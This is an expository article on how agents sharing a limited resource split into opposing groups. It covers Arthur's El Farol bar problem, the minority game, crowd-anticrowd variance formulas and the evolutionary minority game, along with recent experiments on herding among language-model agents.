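# How opposing groups emerge among agents that share a limited resource

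## Many agents sharing one limited resource

Many resources, such as roads, wireless channels, charging points and computing services, work well up to a certain load, beyond which everyone does badly. Sharing them is a scheduling problem if somebody assigns turns, but otherwise each user has to decide alone whether to go now or hold back, and the right choice depends on what the others are about to do. Researchers call these users agents, which can be people, small programs that follow a few rules or, more recently, software whose choices come from a large language model.

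Agents that share a limited resource often sort themselves into opposing groups whose members act alike. Physicists found this in very simple models in the 1990s, and in 2026 several teams reported various kinds of groupings among language-model agents. Whether such a split helps or harms depends largely on how the groups' sizes compare with the resource's capacity.

### The El Farol bar

The standard example comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). One hundred people decide each week whether to spend Thursday evening at El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is pleasant if fewer than 60 come, so each person goes only if she expects fewer than 60. They don't confer beforehand, and they know only how many came in past weeks.

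Suppose there were one correct way to forecast attendance and everybody used it. If it predicted a quiet night, all 100 people would go and the bar would be packed. If it predicted a crowd, nobody would go. Either way, the forecast would be wrong because everybody believed it. In *The El Farol Bar Problem*, a later summary, Arthur likened this to the Liar's Paradox, in which a sentence declares itself false. People therefore have to make different forecasts for any of them to be right.

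Arthur then simulated the bar. He wrote several dozen simple forecasting rules (the same number as last week, the same as two weeks ago, an average of the last four weeks, last week's figure mirrored around 50) and gave each agent a few at random. Every week, each agent acted on whichever of its rules had recently been most accurate. Average attendance settled at 60, although no agent was aiming for that. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use forecast more than 60 and about 60% forecast fewer, but the particular rules on each side kept changing. The average stayed at 60 because large imbalances corrected themselves. If 70% of the active rules predicted a crowd for some time, only 30 people would come, rules that predicted about 30 would prove accurate, agents would switch to them, and attendance would rise again. This correction requires rules that make different forecasts. If every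 available rule had forecast fewer than 60, all 100 agents would have gone every week.

Arthur concluded that the problem has no solution by pure deduction. Zambrano (2004), in *The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities*, agreed that no definite forecast can be both correct and available to everybody, but pointed out that a forecast in terms of odds can be. The game has mixed-strategy equilibria, in which each player randomises and none would gain by switching. Zambrano also ran Arthur's original code for 10,000 simulated weeks. Mean attendance was 59.07 and the median was exactly 60, but the standard deviation was 12.8, so nights with 45 or 75 people were not unusual.

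### Demand, capacity and the payoff

In abstract form, the El Farol problem consists of N agents, a capacity C, and a yes-or-no request from each agent in each round. *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Collective Dynamics in Competitive, Multi-Agent Populations and Networks* (Johnson and Hui, 2003) treats it as one of a wide class of games, in which the two actions could also be taking one road or another, or buying and selling.

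Demand, A, is the number of agents that request access in a given round. A round is an overload if demand exceeds capacity, C, and the overload rate is the share of such rounds. If demand is below capacity, the unused part, C − A, is waste. The ratio C/N is the share of the population, N, that the resource can serve at once. For example, seven electric cars with two charging points have a ratio of 0.29, which is scarcity, while five points give a ratio of 0.71. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), the source of this example, argues that this ratio, known before anything is installed, determines whether more sophisticated agents help or hurt.

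Both that experiment and Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, score the agents by the same rule:

| | Demand within capacity (A ≤ C) | Overload (A > C) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent requests | +1 | −1 |
| Agent holds back | −1 | +1 |

In the lower right cell, an agent stays away from an overloaded resource and earns a point, though it receives nothing. "Winning" in this literature means guessing the correct side, so an agent with a high win rate may not have received much of the resource.

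The rule can also give the best possible round the same total score as an overload. With three agents and a capacity of one, the resource is used perfectly when one agent requests it. That agent scores +1 and the other two score −1 each, for a total of −1. If two agents request it, the resource overloads. Those two score −1 each and the third scores +1, so the total is again −1. In the good round, the rule penalises the two agents that held back, even though either of them would have caused an overload by joining in.

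Other versions of the game give an agent that stays at home a payoff of zero, whatever happens. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) and *Fair and Efficient Solutions to the Santa Fe Bar Problem* (Farago, Greenwald and Hall) both restate the classical problem this way. Under this rule, an arrangement in which exactly C agents always go becomes stable, because those who go gain and anyone who joined them would lose. It is efficient but, as Farago and colleagues remark, unfair, since the same people go every week. In a fair equilibrium, every agent goes with a probability of about C/N, but the bar is then crowded about half the time and the gains and losses nearly cancel. For 100 agents and a capacity of 60, Farago and colleagues calculate a total payoff of 0.5 when everyone goes with probability 0.6,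 and 47.8 when everyone goes with probability 0.5. Findings made under one payoff rule therefore may not hold under the other.

### Requesting at random

How well would agents do that made no forecasts at all? Let each one request access with probability p, independently of the rest. Demand then follows the binomial distribution: the chance that exactly a agents request is

P(A = a) = (N choose a) × pᵃ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵃ

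and average demand is Np. Setting the average equal to capacity, Np = C, gives p = C/N. This is capacity-matching randomisation, and it is the benchmark against which the 2026 experiments measure their agents.

With three agents and a capacity of one, each agent requests the resource with probability p = 1/3. Nobody requests it with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, and exactly one agent does with probability 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 12/27. The remaining 7/27, or 25.9%, is the overload rate. With four agents and a capacity of two, p is 1/2. Exactly three agents request the resource with probability 4/16 and all four with probability 1/16, so the overload rate is 5/16, or 31.25%.

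These results are not very good. In the three-agent case, the resource stands idle in 30% of rounds, and demand exactly matches capacity in only 44%. As Mori and Johnson acknowledge, lowering p below C/N always reduces overload but increases waste. At p = 0.2, the three agents would overload the resource in about 10% of rounds and leave it unused in 51%. Capacity matching is a reference point that favors neither less overload nor less waste. It also assumes that whoever sets p knows both C and N, which the language-model agents in Johnson's experiment do not.

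Overload rates are also hard to compare between populations of different sizes, because they don't measure how large the overloads are. One hundred agents whose average demand matches a capacity of 60 overload it in a little under half of all rounds, compared with 25.9% for three agents with a capacity of one. But the hundred agents' demand typically differs from capacity by about five, whereas when the three agents overload their resource, demand is at least twice its capacity.

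A more serious difficulty is that agents scored by the +1/−1 rule have no reason to choose C/N. With three agents and a capacity of one, there is exactly one winner if demand is one or two, and no winner if it is zero or three. The expected number of winners per round is therefore

3p(1 − p)² + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p(1 − p)

which is largest at p = 1/2. At that probability the chance of two or three requests is 3/8 + 1/8, an overload rate of 50%. Moving from 1/3 to 1/2 raises the expected number of winners only from 0.67 to 0.75, and it nearly doubles the overloads.

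So a population can overload its resource more often than the benchmark even when its agents do exactly what the payoff rewards. Mori and Johnson present this calculation themselves, and it bears on their results because they told their agents to maximise payoff but judged them on overload. The objection does not apply to their comparison of larger and smaller models, which used four agents and a capacity of two. In that setting, the probability that maximises payoff and the probability that matches capacity are both 1/2.

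### Why similar reasoning is dangerous near capacity

Everything so far assumed that the agents choose independently. Agents that read the same history and reason about it in the same way do not. To see what that costs, start with a single agent that requests with probability p. The variance of its choice, coded as 1 or 0, is p(1 − p). For N independent agents the variances add up to Np(1 − p). If every pair of agents has correlation r (1 if they always choose alike, 0 if their choices are unrelated), then each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes a further r × p(1 − p), and the total is

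Variance of demand = Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

Correlation leaves the average, Np, unchanged but widens the swings around it. This effect grows with r multiplied by N − 1, so in a large population a correlation too faint to notice between any two agents can dominate. If 100 people went to Arthur's bar independently with probability 0.6, attendance would have a standard deviation of about 4.9. Zambrano measured a standard deviation of 12.8, which means the variance was nearly seven times as large. According to the formula, an average correlation of only about 0.06 would produce that increase.

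Near capacity, there is no slack to absorb such swings. When average demand equals the capacity C, even one request above the average overloads the resource. Four agents that each request the resource half the time and always act together send either four requests or none. With a capacity of two, they overload the resource in half of all rounds, compared with 31.25% if they acted independently, and leave it unused in the other half.

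Mori and Johnson also argue that positive correlation raises the probability of overload. This holds in the small populations they study, but not in general. If ten agents share a resource with a capacity of one, and each requests it a tenth of the time, independent agents overload it in 26% of rounds. Agents that always act together overload it in only 10% of rounds, but all ten then request it at once. Positive correlation always makes total demand more variable, and when the resource is very scarce, it can make overloads rarer but much worse.

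There is direct evidence that language models correlate in this way. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, gave four separate copies of a model a joint task in which about a third of the group should take part. The group's loss was the squared gap between the actual share and that target. When each copy had its own random identifier in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as well as independent draws. When the four copies shared one identifier, the average participation rate stayed the same, but around 90% of groups became unanimous and the loss rose to between 3.5 and 3.8 times the independent value, close to the formula's maximum of 4 for four agents. The models had been treating the identifier as a number and taking part if it fell in the bottom third of its range.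 This method works well when each copy has its own number, but it pushes copies with the same number towards the same choice.

Herding occurs when many agents make the same choice at once because they reason or learn alike. Shared information can cause it even without a shared random number. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a second experiment by the same team, in which 16 agents each had one job to run on either of two servers. One server could take six jobs a round and the other two, and excess requests had to try again. In all 12 groups where agents could see the previous round's traffic, all 16 agents went to the large server, the ten left over all switched to the small one, and the remaining eight all went back. Two jobs were still waiting after three rounds, although a good split would have finished all 16 in two.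 Agents that could not see the traffic finished sooner.

The same factor, 1 + (N − 1)r, also appears outside resource sharing. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the forecasting errors of agents running the same model, at which ten agents are worth about 1.4 independent ones. The figure does not transfer directly to resource sharing, because it measures factual errors rather than requests for access, but it suggests how alike copies of a model can be. Similarity helps when agents need to match each other. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a study of coordination games, argues that what makes language-model agents good at coordinating also makes them fragile where diverse actions are valuable.

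Correlation can also be negative, as it is between opposing groups. Suppose four agents form two pairs, and each pair always does the opposite of the other. The correlation is 1 within a pair and −1 across pairs, which averages −1/3 over all pairs of agents. The formula then gives a variance of zero, because demand is two in every round. That exactly matches a capacity of two, but it overloads a capacity of one in every round.

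### Five meanings of "group"

Researchers have used "group", "crowd", "faction" and "tribe" for at least five different things, and mistaking a result about one for a result about another causes much confusion. Neil Johnson has published work on four of these things.

In the models that Johnson and Hui describe, a strategy is a table of what to do after every possible run of recent outcomes. Agents that use the same table form a crowd, and those that use the table with every entry reversed form its anticrowd. The two groups make opposite choices in every round, even if their members have never communicated.

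Agents can have the same disposition. In *Self-Organized Segregation within an Evolving Population*, Johnson, Hui and colleagues (1999) gave all agents the same prediction and each agent an adjustable probability of following it rather than acting against it. (They call this probability p, but it is not the probability of requesting used above.) The population drifted towards the extremes of always following the prediction and never following it. Agents with the same disposition behave alike only near those extremes, since two agents that each follow the prediction half the time will often act differently.

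A faction has identifiable members who favour or follow one another. In Johnson's 2026 experiment, a program records each agent's faction, lets loyalty rise or fall, and moves an agent to another faction when its loyalty falls too low. Johnson calls these factions "tribes".

Agents can also share a label. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) told language-model agents which model family each of them came from, then had them agree on a leader or on whom to remove. They define factionalism as a tendency to form groups that share an identity, and they test for it by checking whether clusters of agents that agree with one another correspond to the visible labels. The clusters did correspond to the labels, even when the researchers had shuffled them so that they no longer matched the underlying models. These games did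 not involve a scarce resource.

The loosest sense of "group" is the behavioural type, which Mori and Johnson also call a "tribe". They pooled 154 agents from 43 separate runs, each with three or four agents, and used a clustering algorithm to sort them by behaviour, such as how often they requested access and how long they went without it. Two agents of the same type may never have been in the same run, much less acted as allies.

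## Crowds and anticrowds in the minority game

Arthur's forecasting rules were a loose collection, so nobody could count the possible rules or tell which were opposites. Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997), reduced the El Farol problem to a simpler contest, the minority game, in which both can be done exactly. The idea of a crowd with an opposing anticrowd comes from later work on this game.

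### The rules

In each round, an odd number of agents, N, choose between two sides, 0 and 1. Agents on the less crowded side each earn a point and the rest earn nothing, so at most (N − 1)/2 agents can win. If choosing side 1 means requesting a resource, the resource's capacity is (N − 1)/2, or just under half the population. The standard game fixes this ratio of capacity to population, so it cannot be used to study the effects of scarcity or abundance, although Challet and Zhang report that Arthur's 60% threshold gives similar results.

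After each round the agents learn which side won, but not by how much. They remember the last m winning sides, so there are 2^m possible histories, or four when m = 2. A strategy is a lookup table that lists one choice for each history. Each of the 2^m rows can hold a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^(2^m) strategies, which is 16 for m = 2, 256 for m = 3 and more than four billion for m = 5.

At the start, each agent draws a few strategies at random, usually two, and keeps them for the whole game. After every round, it gives a virtual point to each of its strategies that would have picked the winning side, whether or not it used that strategy. In the next round, it plays the strategy with the most virtual points, breaking ties by coin toss.

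Here are four of the 16 strategies for m = 2. X picks the side that won the last round and Y picks the side that won the round before. X′ and Y′ are their opposites.

| Last two winning sides, older first | X | X′ | Y | Y′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose five agents hold these pairs of strategies: agent 1 has X and Y, agent 2 has X and Y′, agent 3 has X and X′, agent 4 has X′ and Y, and agent 5 has X′ and Y′. The game starts from the history 0, 1 with all scores at zero. In rounds 1 and 3 the scores are tied, so each agent whose two strategies disagree tosses a coin to choose between them. The table shows one possible set of results.

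| Round | History | Scores of X, X′, Y, Y′ | Agents on side 0 | Agents on side 1 | Winning side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 1 |

The agents face the same history in rounds 3 and 4. In round 3 side 0 wins narrowly, and X and Y each earn a point because both pick 0 after that history. Every agent that holds X or Y therefore plays it in round 4. Four of the five agents crowd onto side 0 and lose, and only agent 5, which holds neither, wins. The scores of all four strategies are then equal again. Over the four rounds the agents earn six of a possible eight points, slightly fewer than the 6.25 they would average by flipping coins.

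### Too few histories, or too many

When demand swings widely, the winning minority can be very small, so fewer agents earn points than could have. Challet and Zhang simulated 1,001 agents with memories of 6, 8 and 10 rounds and found that the swings shrank as memory grew, but they had seen only part of the curve. Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses* (1999), ran 32 games of 10,000 rounds at each memory length, with 101 agents and two strategies per agent. If those agents flipped coins, demand would have a variance of N/4, or about 25, and a standard deviation of about 5. With short memories, the variance was much higher. It was lowest at a memory of six rounds (m = 6), where it was well below the coin-flip level, and rose back towards that level as memory grew longer.

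Savit and colleagues then varied N as well and found that, to a good approximation, the variance per agent depended only on 2^m/N, the number of histories divided by the number of agents. The variance per agent was lowest at a ratio of about 0.5. Challet, Marsili and Zecchina, in *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents* (2000), later calculated the turning point exactly for very large populations with two strategies per agent, and got 0.3374.

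Rounds 3 and 4 of the small game above show why agents do worse than coin flips when histories are few, and Savit and colleagues explain how the same mechanism works in a large population. The first time a particular history appears, the scores favour neither side, and the agents split roughly evenly. Suppose side 1 wins by a little. Every strategy that picks side 1 after this history gains a point. The next time the history appears, an agent chooses side 1 unless both of its strategies pick 0, which has a probability of one quarter. About 75% of the population crowds onto side 1 and loses. The strategies that picked 0 then gain a point, the scores are level again, and the cycle can start again.

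The excess in the crowded round is a fixed share of the population, so below the critical ratio the standard deviation of demand grows in proportion to N. Above the critical ratio, the standard deviation grows only with the square root of N, as it does for coin flips.

### Pairing each strategy with its opposite

*Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market* (Johnson, Hart and Hui, 1999) proposes a way to calculate these swings from the sizes of each crowd and its anticrowd.

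Let n agents play a strategy (the crowd) and n′ play its opposite (the anticrowd). When the strategy picks side 1, the pair of groups sends n agents there, and when it picks side 0, the pair sends n′. If both happen equally often, the average is (n + n′)/2, and demand from this pair is always (n − n′)/2 above or below it. The variance is the square of that distance, (n − n′)²/4. Adding up all the pairs gives

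Variance of demand = sum over pairs of (n − n′)²/4

The addition is valid only if different pairs choose independently. That is not true of the full list of strategies, since two strategies can differ in their response to a single history. Hart, Jefferies and colleagues therefore used a shorter list of 2^(m+1) strategies in *Crowd-anticrowd model of the Minority Game* (2000). Any two strategies on this list are either exact opposites or agree on half of the histories. Using the shorter list barely changes the fluctuations. For m = 2, it has eight strategies in four pairs: X and X′, Y and Y′, "always 0" and "always 1", and a last pair that depends on whether the two previous winners were the same.

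The formula can be applied to 64 agents, an even number chosen to keep the figures round. If they flipped coins, the variance would be 64/4 = 16.

| How the 64 agents divide within the four pairs | Variance of demand | Compared with coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 8 against 8 in every pair | 0 | none |
| 16 against 0 in every pair | 256 | 16 times |
| 64 against 0 in one pair | 1,024 | 64 times |
| 15 against 1, 13 against 3, 11 against 5, 9 against 7 | 84 | 5.25 times |

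In the first row, every crowd has an anticrowd of equal size, and exactly 32 agents choose each side in every round. In the second row, the agents still use four unrelated strategies, but no crowd has an anticrowd, and the variance is 16 times what it would be if the agents flipped coins. A variety of strategies is therefore not enough to steady demand when many agents use each one.

The last row shows what the rules of the game tend to produce at m = 2. An agent with two random draws from eight strategies has a probability of 1 − (7/8)² = 15/64 of holding the top-scoring one, which it then plays. It plays the lowest-scoring strategy only if it drew that one twice, which has a probability of 1/64. These two strategies are opposites, since one earns a point exactly when the other doesn't, so the biggest crowd faces the smallest anticrowd. This calculation assumes a clear ranking of scores.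 If a strategy's popularity is instead unrelated to that of its opposite, Hart and colleagues' formula gives half the variance. The variances in their simulated games were scattered around the two estimates.

With 101 agents and a longer memory of m = 5, the short list has 64 strategies, and many agents are stuck with two that are doing badly. These agents form the anticrowds that are missing at shorter memories. Hart and colleagues found that the opposite of the most popular strategy then tends to be popular too, so the two groups' choices mostly cancel. The groups never become exactly equal in the standard game, though they can in a variant where the agents' dispositions evolve. At m = 10 there are 2,048 strategies, and hardly any has more than one user, so there are almost no crowds or anticrowds and demand behaves almost as if the agents flipped coins. Hart and colleagues' approximation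 for long memories puts the variance at 61% of the coin-flip level for m = 7 and 95% for m = 10.

Hart and colleagues first tested this account by taking the number of users of each strategy from their simulations and putting these numbers into the formula, which closely reproduced the measured fluctuations. This confirms that the formula works when the group sizes are known, but doesn't explain those sizes. They then derived the popularity of each strategy from probabilities like the 15/64 above. The agreement was still good, although for most memory lengths they had to take from simulations how often a popular strategy has a popular opposite. *Trading behavior and excess volatility in toy markets* describes the 1999 version as an approximation that ignores how the game develops over time, but accepts that it fits the simulations below the critical ratio.

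No agent knows that it belongs to a crowd. Johnson and colleagues state explicitly that agents have no information about other individual agents and cannot communicate. Agents also don't learn how many chose each side. Two agents in the same crowd may be in different crowds in the next round because one of them has a second strategy that has just overtaken the first. An observer with access to every agent's lookup tables can list the members of a crowd, but the members don't act out of loyalty to it or hostility to the anticrowd.

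### Memory as a test of capability

Memory was the first capability researchers varied in this game, and it affects individuals and populations differently.

A longer memory helps an individual agent up to a point. Challet and Zhang mixed agents with memories of 1 to 10 rounds in one population of 1,001. Those with longer memories earned more on average, at the expense of the others, but the advantage levelled off at about six rounds. Savit and colleagues' results suggest where the advantage comes from. In a game among 101 agents that all remembered four rounds (m = 4), each side won half the time after every four-round history, so no strategy based on four rounds could beat guessing. The agents' own play had removed the information they could use, but five-round histories still contained a pattern that an agent with a longer memory could use.

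When all agents have the same memory, their performance depends on how large that memory is relative to the population. Agents that remember six rounds do about as well as they can in a group of 101. In a group of 1,001, the same agents have a ratio of 0.064, far below the critical value, and the low-memory formulas of Hart and colleagues give a variance between 2.6 and 5.2 times the coin-flip level. The larger group would need a memory of eight or nine rounds to do about as well as it can. Memory beyond the best point also makes the whole population worse off, but only as far as the coin-flip level, so too little memory does far more harm than too much.

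*Trader dynamics in a model market* reports that a population that mixes agents with two different memory lengths can have higher average winnings than one where all agents have the same memory length.

Challet and Zhang also let memory evolve. From time to time a copy of the best agent replaced the worst, and occasionally the copy remembered one round more or less than its parent. Average memory rose from m = 2 and then settled, at a higher level among 1,001 agents than among 101. In a separate run with exact copies, the population eventually consisted of clones of a single agent, which differed only in their current scores, and demand swung violently.

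### Invented histories

All this treats m as the length of a record of the past. In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game* (1999), Cavagna tested whether the record has to be real. In each round he replaced the true history with a random string of m zeros and ones and showed the same string to every agent. The agents looked up their choices as usual and scored their strategies by which side won. With up to 101 agents, the fluctuations were the same as in the ordinary game, including the minimum. When he gave each agent a different random string, all coordination disappeared and the results matched those of agents choosing by coin flip.

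The agents need a common signal, whether or not it is true. This fits the crowd-anticrowd account, in which two agents with the same table act together, and two with opposite tables cancel, only if they look up the same row. Cavagna concluded that m matters because it fixes the number of rows in a strategy, and he complained that names such as "memory" and "intelligence" had given it undeserved importance. This matters to anyone who reads the game as evidence about clever agents, because raising m in this model gives agents more situations in which they can differ from one another but doesn't make them better at understanding what is going on.

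Challet and Marsili, in *Relevance of memory in Minority Games* (2000), later confirmed Cavagna's result below the critical ratio but found that true and random histories give clearly different results above it. There, one side tends to win more often after certain histories, so some histories come up more often than others in a real game. The agents in effect face fewer than 2^m histories, which makes the fluctuations somewhat smaller than with random strings.

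In *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, Ho, Man and colleagues then found a difference on the crowded side too, which earlier simulations had missed because they used only about 100 agents. They used up to 3,232 agents and averaged over 1,000 games per setting. When the ratio fell below about 0.2, real histories produced larger fluctuations than random ones, and the gap widened as the population grew. They argue that a real game tends to run through every history twice in 2^(m+1) rounds, with each side winning once after each history, which makes all the scores level again. Random histories lack this regular reset, so scores drift further apart and agents keep the same strategy for longer. Using real rather than random histories changes the size of the fluctuations at both ends of the curve but not its overall shape.

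### Agents that allow for their own effect

The agents in the standard game make a systematic mistake when they score their strategies. Suppose 51 of 101 agents choose side 1 and 50 choose side 0. Side 0 wins, and each of the 51 losers gives a virtual point to any of its strategies that would have put it on side 0. But if one of those losers had switched to side 0, that side would have had 51 agents and lost, so the strategy earned its point only because the agent did not use it.

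The error persists in large populations, even though one agent among 101 seems too small to matter. *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem* (Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, 2000) analyses a version of the game in which gains and losses are proportional to the imbalance between the sides. In this version, agents overrate each strategy they aren't playing by an average of one point per round, so they all keep abandoning strategies that are no worse than the alternatives.

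The remedy is to score each strategy by what it would really have earned, counting the agent's own move. Agents that do this settle into a Nash equilibrium, where none of them would gain by changing strategy, and the fluctuations are much smaller. For two strategies per agent and a ratio 2^m/N equal to α, the theoretical minimum as a fraction of the coin-flip variance is

(1 − 1/√(πα))²

when α is above 1/π, or about 0.32, and zero when it is below. At α = 1 this comes to 19%, and simulated equilibria lay close to the minimum. Adding agents lowers α, so in this game a larger population coordinates better, whereas in the standard game it eventually falls into crowding. Challet and colleagues express the difference in terms of what each population ends up minimising. Standard agents make the winning side as hard to predict as possible, while agents that count their own moves reduce the total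 losses.

To score strategies accurately, agents need to know what would have happened if they had acted differently, and they may not have that information. Marsili and colleagues found that agents can instead add a bonus to the score of whichever strategy they are currently playing. A bonus of one point offsets the average error. Below the critical ratio, any bonus, however small, cuts the fluctuations by a definite amount. In that region the winning side is already unpredictable, and the remaining fluctuations come from agents switching back and forth between strategies that look equally good. A slight preference for the current strategy is enough to stop the switching. Above the critical ratio, the improvement is gradual.

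The bonus also benefits the agent that adopts it. If the other agents don't change their behaviour, the agent's average earnings rise or stay the same as the bonus increases up to one point. With a larger bonus, the agent may keep using a strategy that isn't its best.

Fluctuations also shrink when agents react less quickly to small differences in score. *Trading behavior and excess volatility in toy markets* attributes the excess fluctuations to the combination of reacting too quickly to these differences and ignoring one's own effect.

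*Efficient strategy for Parallel Minority Games* (Vemula and Biswas, 2025) reviews a variant of the game in which agents know the size of the crowd and switch sides at random with a probability based on that size. They very quickly reach the most even split possible, but then nobody moves again, and the same agents win every round. Agents that always use one lookup table don't get stuck in quite this way, since the table can assign them different sides after different histories.

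Whether agents allow for their own effect also determines whether having more strategies to choose from is useful. In the standard game, Challet and Zhang gave 1,001 agents between two and nine strategies each, and average success fell as the number rose. Marsili and colleagues explain this through the critical ratio, which is approximately s/2 − 0.66, where s is the number of strategies per agent. For 101 agents with a memory of six rounds, 2^m/N is 0.63. This is well above the critical ratio of 0.34 for two strategies each, but below the ratio of 0.84 for three, which puts the same population on the crowded side. Yet as long as the winning side is at all predictable, each agent has a reason to want another strategy, because it could exploit the pattern better. Marsili and colleagues compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people who each pursue their own gain exhaust a shared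 resource. Among agents that allow for their own effect, extra strategies instead reduce the fluctuations.

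## How a population splits by disposition and by role

Agents in the standard minority game keep the strategies they drew at the start. In 1999 Johnson and colleagues instead gave each agent a single number to adjust, and the population split into two camps that did the opposite of each other in nearly every round. The split arises because each agent's choice affects the result, an effect that agents in the standard game overlook. This split is less general than it first seemed. Another learning rule instead divides a population into agents that always use the resource and agents that never do.

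### The evolutionary minority game

As in the standard game, the agents choose between two sides, here called rooms, and the minority wins. All of them consult the same register, which lists every possible run of the last m results and the room that won the last time that run occurred. If room 1 won after the most recent run of three wins for room 0, the register predicts room 1 the next time room 0 wins three in a row. An agent's disposition, p, is the probability that it goes to the predicted room, so an agent with p = 1/2 in effect tosses a coin. (Johnson's 2026 experiment with language-model agents uses the same kind of disposition.)

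A win adds a point to an agent's score and a loss takes one away. When the score falls below a threshold, the agent draws a new p at random from a range around the old one and its score resets to zero. The main simulation had 101 agents and a threshold of −4, and each new p lay within 0.1 of the old one.

Whatever the starting distribution of dispositions, most agents ended up near p = 0 or p = 1, and few stayed in between. One might have expected an even spread, since every agent is trying to do what the others don't, or a cluster around 1/2, since no disposition is best in advance. Attendance in each room varied less than it would have if the agents had tossed coins. Agents kept a disposition for roughly 80 rounds on average, compared with the roughly 40 that Johnson and colleagues estimated for a population choosing at random.

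The length of the memory made almost no difference, and neither did replacing the register with a fixed or random one. All agents see the same prediction, so a better prediction gives none of them an advantage.

The two camps are a crowd and an anticrowd of about equal size. They swap rooms as the prediction changes, and each wins about half the time. Individual agents keep moving between the camps while the overall distribution stays the same.

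### Why agents in the middle lose

In a group of three agents with dispositions of 0, 1/2 and 1, the two extreme agents always choose different rooms, so whichever room the third agent enters has two agents in it. The third agent therefore loses every round, and the other two each win half of theirs.

Johnson and colleagues worked through all 27 ways of giving three agents dispositions of 0, 1/2 or 1. Every arrangement with at least one agent at each extreme has one winner per round, which is the most possible. Three agents at 1/2 do worse, because a quarter of the time they all pick the same room and nobody wins. If the population spends more time in the arrangements that always have a winner, each extreme disposition is more common than 1/2, by up to 2.5 to 1. The calculation assumes that the population favours these arrangements and doesn't explain why it should.

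Lo, Hui and Johnson, in *Theory of the evolutionary minority game*, supplied the missing explanation. They calculated an agent's chance of winning a round as

Chance of winning = 1/2 − 2p(1 − p)G

where G is the probability that the other N − 1 agents split exactly evenly between the rooms. Somebody who bet on the winning room without entering either would be right half the time. The second term is the cost of taking part, and it is largest at p = 1/2 and zero at the extremes.

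Any agent, extreme or not, loses when the others split evenly, whichever room it enters, but only extreme agents make up for these losses. The theory assumes that the whole population, including the agent itself, is balanced between the rooms on average. If one agent always follows the prediction, the others must therefore lean very slightly against it, which raises the follower's chance of winning by just enough to offset its losses from ties. If an agent tosses a coin instead, the others don't lean either way, so it gets no such advantage.

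The disadvantage is small in any one round. For 101 agents with evenly spread dispositions, G is about 0.097, so a coin-tosser wins about 45% of rounds. It loses about a tenth of a point per round on average and reaches −4 after about 41 rounds. By the same formula, an agent with p = 0.05 lasts over 200 rounds. Each new p is a random draw from the band, so agents accumulate at the extremes only because they leave them more slowly. In the long run, the number of agents at each disposition is proportional to how long agents keep that disposition.

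Lo and colleagues found that the predicted chances of winning agreed well with simulations of 51, 101 and 201 agents. The gap in those chances between extreme and middling agents shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, so in very large populations a different disadvantage can outweigh it.

### When losses cost more than gains

In all these results, the prize for winning equals the fine for losing. Hod and Nakar's *Self-Segregation vs. Clustering in the Evolutionary Minority Game* varies the ratio of prize to fine, R. With 10,001 agents and R = 1, the population split into the usual two camps. At R = 0.971, where the fine is only 3% larger than the prize, it gathered around p = 1/2 instead. At R = 0.992, it had two peaks some way in from the extremes of p.

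Many real resources have a ratio below 1. Hod and Nakar's examples include a temporary worker who is fired for arriving late because of a traffic jam and so loses far more than a day's pay.

In populations of 1,001 agents, a low ratio made the minority smaller on average than if agents had chosen by coin toss. Agents did best at a ratio slightly above 1. At much higher ratios, they rarely reached the threshold, so they kept their dispositions and did worse again.

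Agents with p = 1/2 choose independently of one another, so the model doesn't support Hod and Nakar's suggestion that agents in a tough environment try to do the same as the majority. Nor does it support their description of the clustering as confusion and indecision in hard times. The poor results come from the average disposition, which swings back and forth around 1/2, so that the population leans towards the prediction for a while and then against it.

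Chen, Wang and Yuan, in *Theory of Phase Transition in the Evolutionary Minority Game*, found a better explanation by reducing the population to three groups: agents that always follow the prediction, agents that never follow it, and agents that toss a coin. Coin-tossers win less often because of the effect of their own choices, as in Lo and colleagues' theory. Agents in the other two groups, the extreme agents, win less often on average whenever those groups are unequal in size, because the larger group usually loses and contains most of the extreme agents. The figures below apply this to 101 agents and show how often an average member of each kind wins.

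| Always follow / never follow / toss a coin | Extreme agents win | Coin-tossers win |
|---|---|---|
| 35 / 35 / 31 | 50% | 43% |
| 40 / 30 / 31 | 43% | 49% |

In the second row, the camp of 40 loses 96% of rounds. Moving five agents from one camp to the other reverses which kind of agent does better.

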